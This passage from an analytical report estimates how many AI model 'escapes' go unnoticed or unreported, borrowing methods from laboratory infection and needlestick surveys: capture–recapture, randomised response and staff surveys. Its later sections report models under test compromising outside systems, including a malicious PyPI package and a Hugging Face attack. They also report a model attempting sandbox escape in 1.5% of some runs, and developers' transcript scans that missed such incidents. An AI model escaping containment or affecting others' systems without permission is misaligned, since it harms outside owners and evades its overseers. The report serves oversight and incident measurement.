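That multiplier needs two corrections, and both lower it. First, the Fund's list ended in 2010, while the survey ran to 2012. Willemarck and colleagues estimate 15 to 20 infections a year, so the multiplier for the four years to 2010 is about 30 to 40. Second, only 45% of the infections in the survey were proven to come from the laboratory. Counting only those, over the full period, gives a multiplier of about 17 to 21, which is still several times the multiplier of three from the 1951 survey.

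A 1999 royal decree also requires employers to tell the labour ministry about any incident that may have released a microbe capable of causing serious illness. The ministry had received no such reports by the time of the study. Part of the reason is that only about 40% of the officers had heard of the decree. But four institutions that had infections and knew about the decree had not reported them to the ministry either. A legal duty to report therefore can't be taken as evidence that p₃, the chance that an internal report goes to an authority, is high.

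The two Epstein-Barr infections show that the survey missed cases as well. Capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists, puts a number on this:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both.

Multiplying the Fund's 4 cases by the survey's 75 and dividing by the 2 cases found in both gives 150, or 188 with the upper figure of 94. The survey found half of the Fund's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases. But four cases are far too few for confidence, because finding two of them is compatible with the survey having found anything from 7% to 93% of infections. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent and that cases can be matched between them. Both lists were anonymous, so the cases were matched by disease alone. The 150 is best treated as a sign that 75 to 94 is too low.

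The way researchers ask about infections seems to matter as much as whom they ask. An earlier survey of 137 laboratories in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, had a 49% response rate and identified two infections. The later staff survey had almost the same response rate and found 68.

### Two reviews of the published cases

Most people who need a number for laboratory infections take it from a literature review. Blacksell and colleagues found 309 infections in a review covering January 2000 to September 2021. A 2025 review by an overlapping group of authors covers 2000 to 2024 and includes 712 infections from 250 reports. A reader comparing these totals could easily conclude that laboratories became much more dangerous after 2021.

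The additional years explain only a little of the increase. Blacksell and colleagues found about 14 infections a year, so another three and a quarter years at that rate would add 46, or 11% of the 403 extra cases. If all 403 were new, laboratories would have published about 124 infections a year since late 2021, almost nine times the earlier rate. A few large outbreaks could account for some of that, but most of the increase probably comes from wider searching and looser inclusion rules.

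A Belgian list by Willemarck and colleagues is direct evidence that the first review, by Blacksell and colleagues, left out many older cases. The list covers infections published between 2000 and 2012. By coincidence, it also totals 309, but the infections on it are quite different. It has 123 infections with *Brucella*, a bacterium that people usually catch from livestock, while the first review has 28 for a period nine years longer. A microbe-by-microbe comparison shows that at least 113 infections on the Belgian list are missing from the first review. If the 2025 review included them, they would account for another 28% of the increase.

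Blacksell and colleagues may well have seen those cases, because they searched the Belgian biosafety service's website, where Willemarck and colleagues kept their list. But they excluded reports with too little detail and those based on blood tests of staff, and accepted only 94 of the 164 reports they identified. A strict rule is reasonable for studying the causes of infections, but it makes the total a poor estimate of how many infections there were, or even how many were published.

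The review's infections are also spread very unevenly across its sources. Nine online reports supplied 166 of them, more than the 143 from 85 journal articles. One *Salmonella* outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109. Without the public health investigation of that outbreak, the review's worldwide total for two decades would have been a third lower.

The Belgian survey suggests how many infections such a review misses. Blacksell and colleagues report at most eight infections from Belgium in almost 22 years, while the survey found 75 to 94 in about five. They report one tuberculosis infection worldwide. The Belgian survey found 12 to 15 infections with the tuberculosis bacterium or its close relatives, and the Fund for Occupational Diseases recognised seven cases of tuberculosis among Belgian laboratory staff between 2000 and 2010. Some of the difference comes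 from definitions, since the review may not count a positive test without illness as an infection. But the Fund's seven cases, all from one small country, were recognised diseases.

Published infections are also more likely to have a known cause. Blacksell and colleagues could assign a cause to about 87% of the published cases they reviewed, compared with 53% in the Belgian survey and 16–20% in Sulkin and Pike's. Blacksell's category of procedural error is broad and includes suspected mistakes, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a case is easier to write up when its cause is clear. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) attributes nearly 70% of the known causes to avoidable human error, and that share might be different among unpublished infections.

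Between the two reviews, deaths rose from 8 to at least 13, a factor of 1.6, while infections rose by a factor of 2.3. This is consistent with fatal cases being harder to miss, although the numbers are small. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, all earlier lists of dangerous exposures are also incomplete, partly because they draw on case studies that depend on people reporting their own accidents.

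### Klotz's infections

American laboratories must report incidents involving recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). For *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, Klotz (2019) used a freedom of information request to obtain the reports from level 3 and 4 laboratories for 2004 to 2017. They covered 128 incidents, all at level 3, and he attributed 67% of them to human error.

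In the reports he identified 11 "undetected or unreported" infections. The name is confusing, because all 11 were eventually both detected and reported. Klotz means that nobody in charge knew of the infection when it happened, so the infected person went home and could have passed it on. Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, describes each case:

- Three researchers caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, from a stock that they believed was a harmless vaccine strain.
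- Three workers had high levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and none could recall an accident.
- Three people tested positive for tuberculosis.
- One researcher caught a meningococcal infection, probably by touching his face with a contaminated glove.
- One student grazed her finger with a needle while working with mice that had chikungunya, a viral disease. She saw no blood and told nobody until she fell ill.

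Of the eleven infections, only the student's followed an event that someone noticed and did not report. In the other ten, people did not realise at the time that anything had gone wrong. If that proportion were typical, better reporting rules would reveal few of the missing infections, and most would have to be found through better detection. Eleven cases are weak evidence for this, and all of them were eventually discovered. Six were found through tests for antibodies or tuberculosis rather than through illness, so an infection with a microbe that nobody tests for would have been much less likely to be found.

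Several of the 11 cases are doubtful. The university did not believe that the three antibody results showed infection in the laboratory, though it had not investigated thoroughly. Klotz replies that it would be very unusual for three people working on Q fever to have caught it anywhere else. Two of the tularaemia cases were only probable. The tuberculosis could have been caught outside the laboratory, and in one case repeated skin tests might have caused the positive result. A strict reader could count only three cases: one of tularaemia, the meningococcal infection and the student's. Klotz left out a twelfth case because a second laboratory's tests were negative.

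Dividing 11 infections by 128 incidents gives about 9%, which is probably higher than the real chance that an incident leads to an infection. Klotz describes reporting to NIH as sporadic, but argues that missing reports don't affect the percentage of incidents that human error caused, because they reduce the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. That holds only if laboratories report human errors and equipment failures equally often. The assumption of equal reporting is much weaker for infections, because a laboratory is more likely to report a sick researcher than a spill that somebody wiped up.

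Klotz also uses infections to estimate how often a dangerous flu virus might escape. From select agent data for 2004 to 2010, he puts the chance that at least one of ten laboratories would have a release over ten years at about 20%. He says the NIH data imply a release probability five to ten times higher. Applying that factor to the yearly rate for each laboratory raises the ten-year chance to between 67% and 89%. The factor can't apply to the 20% directly, because five times 20% would already be 100%.

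NIH and the select agent programme cover different incidents, so the factor of five to ten can't be used as a multiplier for under-reporting to the select agent programme. Tuberculosis, for example, is not a select agent, and NIH requires reports of spills that the select agent rules exempt. Klotz thinks the select agent programme probably receives most of the reports it should, because the FBI enforces its rules. However, a GAO audit found that the programme can miss some kinds of event, such as failed attempts to kill pathogens before shipping them.

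Other objections concern the risk of an epidemic more than the count. Sam Telford, commenting on the supplement, pointed out that few of the infections can spread directly from person to person. Someone who catches tularaemia in a laboratory, for example, poses little danger to other people. This is a good reason not to follow Klotz in calling every such infection a release into the community, but it doesn't reduce the number of infections. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who made bird flu viruses that can spread through the air between mammals, argued that his laboratory's design and staff training should reduce human error. Klotz answers that the laboratories reporting to NIH described similar training and had these infections anyway.

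### What each count measures

The ratios in the table overlap, so multiplying them together would count some losses twice.

| Source | What it compares | Multiplier | Stage it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulkin and Pike, 1951 | Infections known to laboratories with those already published | 3, or about 5 allowing for laboratories that did not reply | From internal knowledge to publication |
| Sulkin and Pike, known accidents | All infections in the survey with those that followed a known accident | 5–6 for a count based on accident logs | Noticing the accident |
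| Phillips and Jemski | Laboratories that had infections with those that listed them | 1.2 | Disclosure to a survey |
| Pike, 1976 | Nothing; a running total | None | None by itself |
| Jacobson and colleagues | Expected infections from a rate per worker with Pike's collection | About 14 (7–23) | From a supervisor's knowledge to a collected list |
| Wurtz and colleagues | Nothing; infections that level 3 and 4 laboratories volunteered | None | Differences between grades of severity |
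| Willemarck and colleagues, staff and officers | Infections that staff named with those that officers named | At least 2.6 | Internal reporting |
| Willemarck and colleagues, official files | Infections in the survey with those known to the Fund | 38–47, or 17–21 for proven cases | From staff knowledge to an authority |
| Blacksell and colleagues and the 2025 review | Two searches of the published record | Up to 2.3, including new cases | Capture by a database |
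| Klotz | Infections that nobody noticed at first with one that a student noticed and did not report | None; the split is 10 to 1 | Detection against internal reporting |

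## Estimating what staff saw but did not report

Someone who notices an escape but doesn't report it usually remembers it, even though no log records it. The obvious way to estimate p₂, the chance that a noticed event gets reported inside the organisation, is therefore to ask staff. Laboratory researchers have asked both safety officers, who answer for a whole institution, and individual workers, whose answers about themselves are much easier to turn into a multiplier.

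### Manheim's survey of biosafety officers

In January 2020 Manheim sent a questionnaire to the mailing list of ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. Sixty officers completed it. They worked with more than 5,000 laboratory staff, and 41 of them were responsible for at least one level 3 laboratory.

Of the 60 officers, 58 (97%) said their laboratories require staff to report exposure to at least some pathogens, but 63% said the reports do not usually leave the institution. Of the 41 officers with a level 3 laboratory, 14 sent reports to a national agency and 12 to a state or local one. Of the other 19, three sent reports to a national agency and none to a state or local one. For near misses, 49 officers described reporting as an internal policy or a best practice, and only two described it as a legal requirement.

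Manheim also asked why workers would or would not report. Forty-nine officers (82%) agreed that workers understand the importance of reporting for their own safety. The same number agreed that there are significant disincentives, and they named these:

| Disincentive | Officers naming it, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Loss of funding | 29 (59%) |
| Job loss | 25 (51%) |
| Complexity and difficulty of reporting | 25 (51%) |
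| Social pressure | 24 (49%) |

These figures may be too low, because 16 of the 60 officers ticked only one box in questions that allowed several. Nine officers said both that legal penalties make workers report and that fear of losing their jobs stops them. Both can be true if workers face legal penalties for not reporting an accident but could lose their jobs for having one.

Officers were also asked whether they knew of unreported exposures to high-risk pathogens. Manheim takes the answers as support for his view that even legally required reports are sometimes late or never made. Only the one officer mentioned earlier estimated what share of incidents is reported, guessing far below 5% for near misses and perhaps above 95% for the most dangerous pathogens.

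### Officers and incidents

For 63% of officers, reports stay inside the institution. The remaining 37% is a share of officers, so it can't be used as p₃, the chance that an internal report goes to an authority, which is a share of incidents.

Even an exact count of the officers who knew of unreported exposures would be little help in estimating how many exposures went unreported. Suppose 60 institutions each have one officer and 20 incidents a year, for a total of 1,200 incidents. If one incident at each institution goes unreported and the officer hears about it, all the officers know of non-reporting, but only 5% of incidents are missing. If six institutions report nothing, their officers know it, and the rest report everything, only 10% of officers know of non-reporting, but 10% of incidents are missing.

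The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Manheim estimates the response rate at 8.7%, and 91% of the officers who named a country were in the United States. He suspects that laboratories with the most relaxed policies are the least likely to have an officer who answers surveys, which would make the results too favourable.

No officer reported having a level 4 laboratory, but seven left the question blank, including the only two with more than 100 people working at level 3. Manheim thinks some may have skipped it on purpose, because level 4 sites are so few that an answer could identify the institution. A survey of staff at leading AI developers would face the same difficulty, because there are only a few such developers.

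### Asking workers about their own accidents

Needlestick injuries, in which a health worker is pricked by a used needle or cut by another sharp instrument, are a good test of reporting because the worker nearly always notices them. The detection probability is close to 1, so most injuries missing from the hospital's records are ones that workers noticed but did not report.

In *A large-scale survey on epidemiology and underreporting of needlestick and sharp injuries*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked health workers across Gansu, a poor province in north-west China, about such injuries in the previous year. The online questionnaire was anonymous, and 6,464 responses passed the quality checks. About a third of the respondents had been injured, and 28.5% of those had not reported it. That gives a reporting probability of 0.715 and a multiplier of 1.4.

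Wang and colleagues describe the 28.5% as a share of injuries, but their tables count each injured worker once. A nurse who had three injuries and reported one is counted either as having reported or as not having reported. *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* shows how much this can matter. In that survey, 89 laboratory workers had 127 incidents, and 56 of the workers (63%) reported incidents. If each of the 56 reported only one, the share of incidents reported is 44%. If the 56 had all the repeat incidents and reported every incident they had, it is 74%. The multiplier for this survey is therefore between 1.4 and 2.3.

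The Gansu figure is low compared with others. Wang and colleagues cite earlier Chinese surveys in which 40% to 95% of injuries went unreported, and Behzadmehr and colleagues' meta-analysis of 41 studies, in which the share was 52% for high-income countries and 88% for South-East Asia. In *Incidence, Knowledge, Attitude and Practice Toward Needle Stick Injury*, a survey in the Saudi city of Abha, more than half of injuries went unreported. Gansu's hospitals may be better at reporting. But the health authorities distributed the questionnaire there, and some staff may not have wanted to tell them about unreported injuries, even anonymously.

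| Survey | Unit | Share reported | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Gansu | Injured workers | 71.5% | 1.4 |
| Belgian laboratory staff, 2007–2012 | Incidents | About 65% | 1.5 |
| Kenyan laboratory staff | Workers with an incident | 63% | 1.6 (1.4–2.3 per incident) |
| Behzadmehr and colleagues, high-income countries | Injuries | 48% | 2.1 |
| Behzadmehr and colleagues, South-East Asia | Injuries | 12% | 8.3 |

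Differences within one survey can be as large as those between countries. In Gansu, 70% of injured workers with no training on such accidents had not reported their injuries, compared with 15% of those trained at least three times a year, which gives multipliers of 3.4 and 1.2. Well-run hospitals may both train more and report more, which could explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues' breakdown by occupation is unusable because its "underreported" column adds up to 1,326 workers, when the total is 606.

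Workers also give different reasons for not reporting than officers do. About half of the non-reporters in Gansu said they had not thought the patient was infectious, and few mentioned fear of blame. Staff in the Belgian survey also mostly said the incident was too minor. But half of Manheim's officers who saw disincentives named fear of job loss. Workers may be more willing to admit a misjudgement than fear, but they know their own reasons, while officers are guessing. If the workers are right, an AI developer would gain more from clear rules about what to report than from promises not to punish anyone.

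Hospitals can check what staff say against their records. Syam, Delos Santos and Hakawi (2013), in *Underreporting of needlestick and sharps injuries at one tertiary care hospital*, compared a Saudi hospital's injury rate from routine reports with the rate from a staff survey for the same year. In Poland, Garus-Pakowska and Górajski (2019), in *Epidemiology of needlestick and sharp injuries among health care workers*, combined the registers of 252 hospitals, which held 9,775 injuries, with 487 staff questionnaires to estimate the real total. The simplest version of the calculation is

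noticed events = events in the internal log ÷ share that staff say they report.

If an AI developer's log has 20 escapes and staff say they report 65% of those they notice, staff noticed about 31.

### Reasons for silence at AI companies

There is less evidence about AI companies, and most of it concerns safety worries in general rather than escapes. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. A summary of that article, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), reported that staff accused managers of putting competition ahead of safety. Someone who believes this might expect managers not to welcome a report that delays a release. That is an inference, though,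 and staff willing to talk to a journalist may be more willing than most to file a report.

Staff may also keep quiet for financial reasons. According to The Information, OpenAI used to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The policy became public in 2024, and OpenAI then dropped it. Because it applied to people who were leaving, it would have affected what former staff said in public more than what current staff told their managers.

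One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* expected official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know their company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Several companies said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they explicitly protect people who report in good faith, but such answers cannot show whether staff believe they are protected.

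The evidence on liability comes from laboratories. Manheim mentions legal liability and public relations as reasons institutions keep reports private, and the immunologist Gigi Kwik Gronvall told Scientific American's *Laboratory Letdowns* that research institutions would rather avoid the blame and bad publicity. AI companies presumably have the same motive, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. The effect of a stock-market listing is harder to guess. Staff with shares would have more to lose from bad news, but a listed company also has to tell investors about serious risks, so a listing could lower p₂ while raising the chance that a reported case becomes public.

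### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

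OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it acted after a "thorough investigation". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it has not published details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

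The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still writing its policies during it. They deny leaking to the press and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

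Wang's account is the most relevant to incident reporting. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. She says OpenAI cited her access to the executive's email as the reason for dismissing her. If that is the whole story, an employee lost her job after reporting her own mistake. Half of Manheim's officers who saw disincentives to reporting thought laboratory workers were afraid of this. OpenAI referred to a number of violations, which suggests it would say there were other reasons for the dismissal.

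p₂ depends on what the remaining staff believe, so an analyst doesn't have to decide whose account is right. Staff who accept OpenAI's account might become more careful with outsiders but report internally as before, while those who accept the researchers' account might share less with outsiders and also report less internally. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect. An analyst could look for one by asking staff separately about events before and after 1 October, and checking whether the share reported fell at OpenAI but not elsewhere.

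### Existing surveys of AI staff

The most quotable figure comes from a poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). In the poll, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% named fear of losing equity.

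The 82% is a share of people, not the share of escapes that go unreported. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who doubted a marketing claim and said nothing counts as a yes. A worker could also stay quiet in one meeting and file a report the next day. The poll is some evidence that fear is common among AI workers, but it can't be used to estimate p₂.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a more careful survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, who do not have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls how people reach the survey, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. These checks are in some tension with its privacy promises, because AIWI says both that it collects no metadata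 and that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

AIWI asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. The answers could help explain a low reporting probability, but would not measure it. The list of eligible companies also leaves out firms that build tests for those companies, although five of the nine published incidents came from test environments built by one such firm, Irregular.

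### A survey that would measure p₂

The survey should go to everyone at developers, outside testing firms and government institutes who is likely to see an escape: people who build test environments, run evaluations, read transcripts or monitor networks. It should include contractors and people who left during the period. Surveying safety managers alone is not enough, since the Belgian officers named far fewer infections than laboratory staff did.

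The recall period needs fixed dates. Wang and colleagues used a period of one year and still list faulty memory as a limitation. Six months is probably better for AI, because the amount of testing changes so quickly. The questionnaire should also define an escape and give examples, because leaving terms undefined makes the counts harder to use, even though it makes the questionnaire easier to answer. Manheim left "incident", "accident" and "release" undefined on the advice of most of the ABSA board members he consulted, and relied on the officers' expertise.

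Most of the questions should ask for numbers:

1. Between 1 July and 31 December, how many times did you learn that a model under test or in training had affected an outsider's system, account or data without the owner's permission?
2. For each case, about how many people in your organisation knew of it, including you?
3. Did anyone report it to the person responsible for incidents?
4. Did the organisation tell anyone outside?

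The answers to the third question give p₂, and the answers to the fourth give a rough p₃. The second question is needed because a case that ten people know about has ten chances of turning up in the survey, while a case that one person kept quiet about has one. Counting each mention equally makes reporting look better than it is. The remedy is to divide each mention by the number of people who knew:

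estimated events = (sum of 1/k over all mentions) ÷ f

where k is the number of people who knew of the case and f is the share of staff who answered.

Suppose 40% of staff answer and give 12 mentions of cases. Eight mentions are of reported cases that four people each knew about, and four are of unreported cases that two people each knew about. Counting mentions would put the share of cases reported at 67%. Dividing each mention by the number of people who knew about the case, and then by the response rate, gives 8 × ¼ ÷ 0.4 = 5 reported cases and 4 × ½ ÷ 0.4 = 5 unreported ones, so p₂ is 0.5. This assumes that the staff who answered are typical and can roughly judge how many others knew.

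Anonymity is harder to protect for AI staff than for thousands of nurses across a province, because a description of an unusual escape may identify both the company and the team. An outside body should hold the answers, avoid asking for descriptions, and publish only combined totals for several organisations. These limits prevent comparisons between companies, but more people will probably answer truthfully.

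### Randomised response

Some people won't trust any promise of anonymity. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method for surveying them, now called randomised response, in which chance partly determines each answer. In a common version, each person rolls a die. On a 1 they answer yes, on a 6 they answer no, and on anything else they answer truthfully. Nobody else sees the die, so a yes doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it.

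The researcher knows how often the die forces an answer and can subtract the effect. Let λ be the share of people who answer yes, q the chance of a forced yes, c the chance of a truthful answer, and π the true share. Then

λ = q + c × π, and so π = (λ − q) ÷ c.

Here q is 1/6 and c is 4/6. Suppose 400 staff answer the question "Did you learn of an escape in the last six months that, as far as you know, nobody reported?" and 100 of them say yes, so λ is 0.25. Then

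π = (0.25 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 0.125.

About 67 of the yeses were forced. The other 33 came from the 267 people who answered truthfully, so about one in eight of them said yes. An employer who somehow saw a particular person's yes would know only that it had about a 42% chance of being true.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of π is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) ÷ c, where n is the number of people. Here that gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 19%. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would give an interval half as wide, so randomised response needs nearly four times as many people for the same precision. Randomised response is also of little use for very rare events. If the true share were 1%, the interval for 400 people would run from below zero to nearly 7%. Some people will also say no even when they roll a 1, because a yes feels incriminating, and this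 makes the estimate too low.

Randomised response again gives a share of people, not a number of escapes, and several people may be thinking of the same escape. It is therefore best used to check the direct survey. Organisers could give a random half of the staff the die and ask the other half the same question directly. If the estimated share is 12% with the die, after subtracting the forced yeses, and 3% without it, many people in the direct survey are probably holding back, which would make its count of unreported escapes too low.

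### Values to use until someone runs the survey

For now, estimates of p₂ have to come from laboratory and hospital data. For serious escapes, a reasonable range is 0.6 to 0.95. The lower bound is slightly below the results from Gansu, Kenya and Belgium, and the upper bound is one officer's guess for the most dangerous pathogens. For minor escapes, the range should be much wider, perhaps 0.05 to 0.65. The lower bound there is the same officer's guess for near misses, and the upper bound is the Belgian figure for ordinary incidents.

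These values apply to escapes that someone came across during other work. When a company assigns people to search old transcripts, as Anthropic did in July, reporting what they find is their job, so p₂ should be close to 1. If all nine published incidents had been found by chance, correcting only for incidents that staff saw but did not report would give an estimate of 6 to 10 serious incidents instead of six, and 5 to 60 minor ones instead of three.

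## Estimating the escapes nobody noticed

Staff cannot report escapes they never noticed, so no survey can measure the detection probability, p₁. But an unnoticed escape has usually left a trace in a transcript or in the logs of the system the model got into. An analyst can search those records again, compare two incomplete lists of escapes, or plant artificial cases and count how many a search finds. Laboratories have used versions of all three methods, but each can underestimate the number of missed escapes.

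### Testing blood for old infections

A person's blood usually contains antibodies against a microbe for months or years after an infection, even if the person never felt ill. A laboratory can therefore test its whole staff and find infections that nobody noticed at the time. Tests of staff revealed six of the 11 infections in Klotz's data.

Tests make mistakes in both directions, so the share of staff who test positive needs a correction:

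true share = (positive share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Suppose 12 of 200 staff, or 6%, test positive on a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The true share is (6% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%), or 3.4%, which is about seven people. About half of the 12 positives are false alarms, and the test has probably missed one infection. If the laboratory already knew of two infections, its detection probability was about 2 in 7, or 0.29.

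Blood tests have limits that also apply to transcripts. A test for one microbe finds only that microbe. Antibodies fade over time, and a developer may similarly delete old transcripts. A positive result also doesn't show where the person caught the infection, so the university in Klotz's Q fever case could dispute that its laboratory was the source. Some laboratories store a blood sample when a worker starts, because any antibodies in it can't have come from the job.

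### Anthropic's searches

A transcript is better evidence than an antibody, since it normally shows what the model did and when. But the number of transcripts makes them difficult to review. The routine reviews Anthropic ran on a sample of them before July 2026 found none of its four incidents.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin a proper search on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic had used AI agents to choose which transcripts to review, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to nearly all the transcripts it had.

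| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reviews before July | A sample of evaluation transcripts | None of the four incidents |
| July | 141,006 runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | The overlooked set | A fourth incident, in one run |
| August, separate check for sandbox failures | Recent internal evaluations of unreleased models | Misconfigurations that models made use of, but no outside system compromised |
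| Final scan, published in September | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents and none as severe |

The final scan had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The seven runs from the four incidents were about one in every 1.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

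The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the scan as evidence of how expensive it is to detect an escape. The title is a little misleading, because Anthropic had found all four incidents before the final scan began, three of them in about a day. But the article points out that under reporting laws, every duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows of it, so a developer that has never searched can truthfully say it has nothing to report.

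Two different things can go wrong in a search:

detection probability = share of escapes in the transcripts searched × share of those that the search recognises.

The July search missed the fourth incident because it did not include the transcripts containing it, so more careful reading would not have helped. Reviewing only a sample of runs can miss incidents in the same way. If a developer reviews a random 10% of its runs, an escape that happened in a single run has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If an incident happened in four runs, like the one with Opus 4.7, there is a 34% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

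The final scan covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the July search, but Claude never reviewed 472 million of them. These would include any escape whose transcript showed none of the signs that the first stage looked for. Such escapes may be rare, since a model can hardly affect an outside system without contacting it. The scan also doesn't rule out minor cases, because Anthropic reported only "no other cases of similar or worse severity". A month later Anthropic disclosed the less severe cases described earlier, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. It says those identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

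When Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations in its first report, the two it could reach immediately had not detected the activity either. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, so that incident passed the detection filter for entry into a database. It failed the attribution filter because the systems treated the package as ordinary malware, and nobody traced it to an AI test until Anthropic searched its transcripts.

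### Tens of thousands of episodes

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The article's unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that. Dividing the reported tens of thousands by the nine incidents published by early September would give a multiplier in the thousands.

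That division is a mistake because the two counts use different definitions. The episodes include both failed and successful attempts, and range from hijacking websites to models prompting themselves. Some come from red-teaming, in which a developer deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Nobody has published how many of the episodes affected an outsider's system without permission, and the share could be very small.

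Mills also gives an example of how such totals can grow. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. But in those tests the model could not solve its task without escaping, so the rate for ordinary tests is probably much lower. Developers running such tests also watch for escape attempts.

The companies already know about these episodes, so the figure can't be used to estimate p₁. If the sources are right, it is evidence that developers have noticed far more episodes than they have published.

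### Two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture, the method behind the earlier Belgian estimate, began as a way to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked. For escapes, the two catches are two lists that different people compiled in different ways.

Let a be the number of cases on one list, b the number on the other, m the number on both, and N the true total. If being on the first list makes no difference to a case's chance of being on the second, then the second list should contain the same share of the first list's cases as of all cases:

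m ÷ a = b ÷ N, and so N = a × b ÷ m.

Suppose a developer finds 12 escapes by searching its transcripts, outside organisations report eight, and four are on both lists. The outside list contains a third of the developer's cases, so it presumably contains a third of all cases. Since it has eight cases, the total would be 24. The two lists together contain 16 different escapes, which leaves eight that nobody found.

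With small numbers this formula tends to give too high a total, and it fails completely if the lists have nothing in common, because m is then zero. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

N = (a + 1) × (b + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1.

For the same lists, the correction lowers the estimate from 24 to 22.4. The 95% interval runs from 16, the number already seen, to about 32. For the Belgian infections, the estimate falls from 150 to about 126.

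Both formulas rest on these assumptions:

- the lists cover the same period and the same kind of event;
- every entry is a real case;
- the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same case;
- being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other;
- on at least one of the lists, every case had the same chance of appearing.

The last two assumptions usually fail, because some escapes are easier for everyone to find. Imagine 100 escapes, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Each list catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 45 cases, with about 32.5 on both, and the formula estimates a total of 62. The lists together already have 57 or 58 cases, so the formula accounts for only about five of the 42 or so that are missing. If neither list could catch any of the hard ones, the estimate would be 50.

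Researchers have also used the method on workplace injuries, where it works better because there are thousands of cases and several official lists. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006), Rosenman and colleagues matched the official national survey's Michigan cases against other databases, including workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61% of the cases in the combined databases, so the combined count was 2.6 times the survey's. When they used capture–recapture to estimate the cases missing from every database, the share missed rose to as much as 68%, which raises the multiplier to 3.1.

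### The audit of failed inactivations

Laboratories often kill or inactivate a pathogen so that staff can study it safely elsewhere. If the method fails, someone may take a live pathogen out of containment believing it is dead. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), GAO tried to count how many times this had happened in the United States from 2003 to 2015. The select agent programme first gave the auditors 10 incidents. The auditors found 11 more, which the programme confirmed, for a total of 21.

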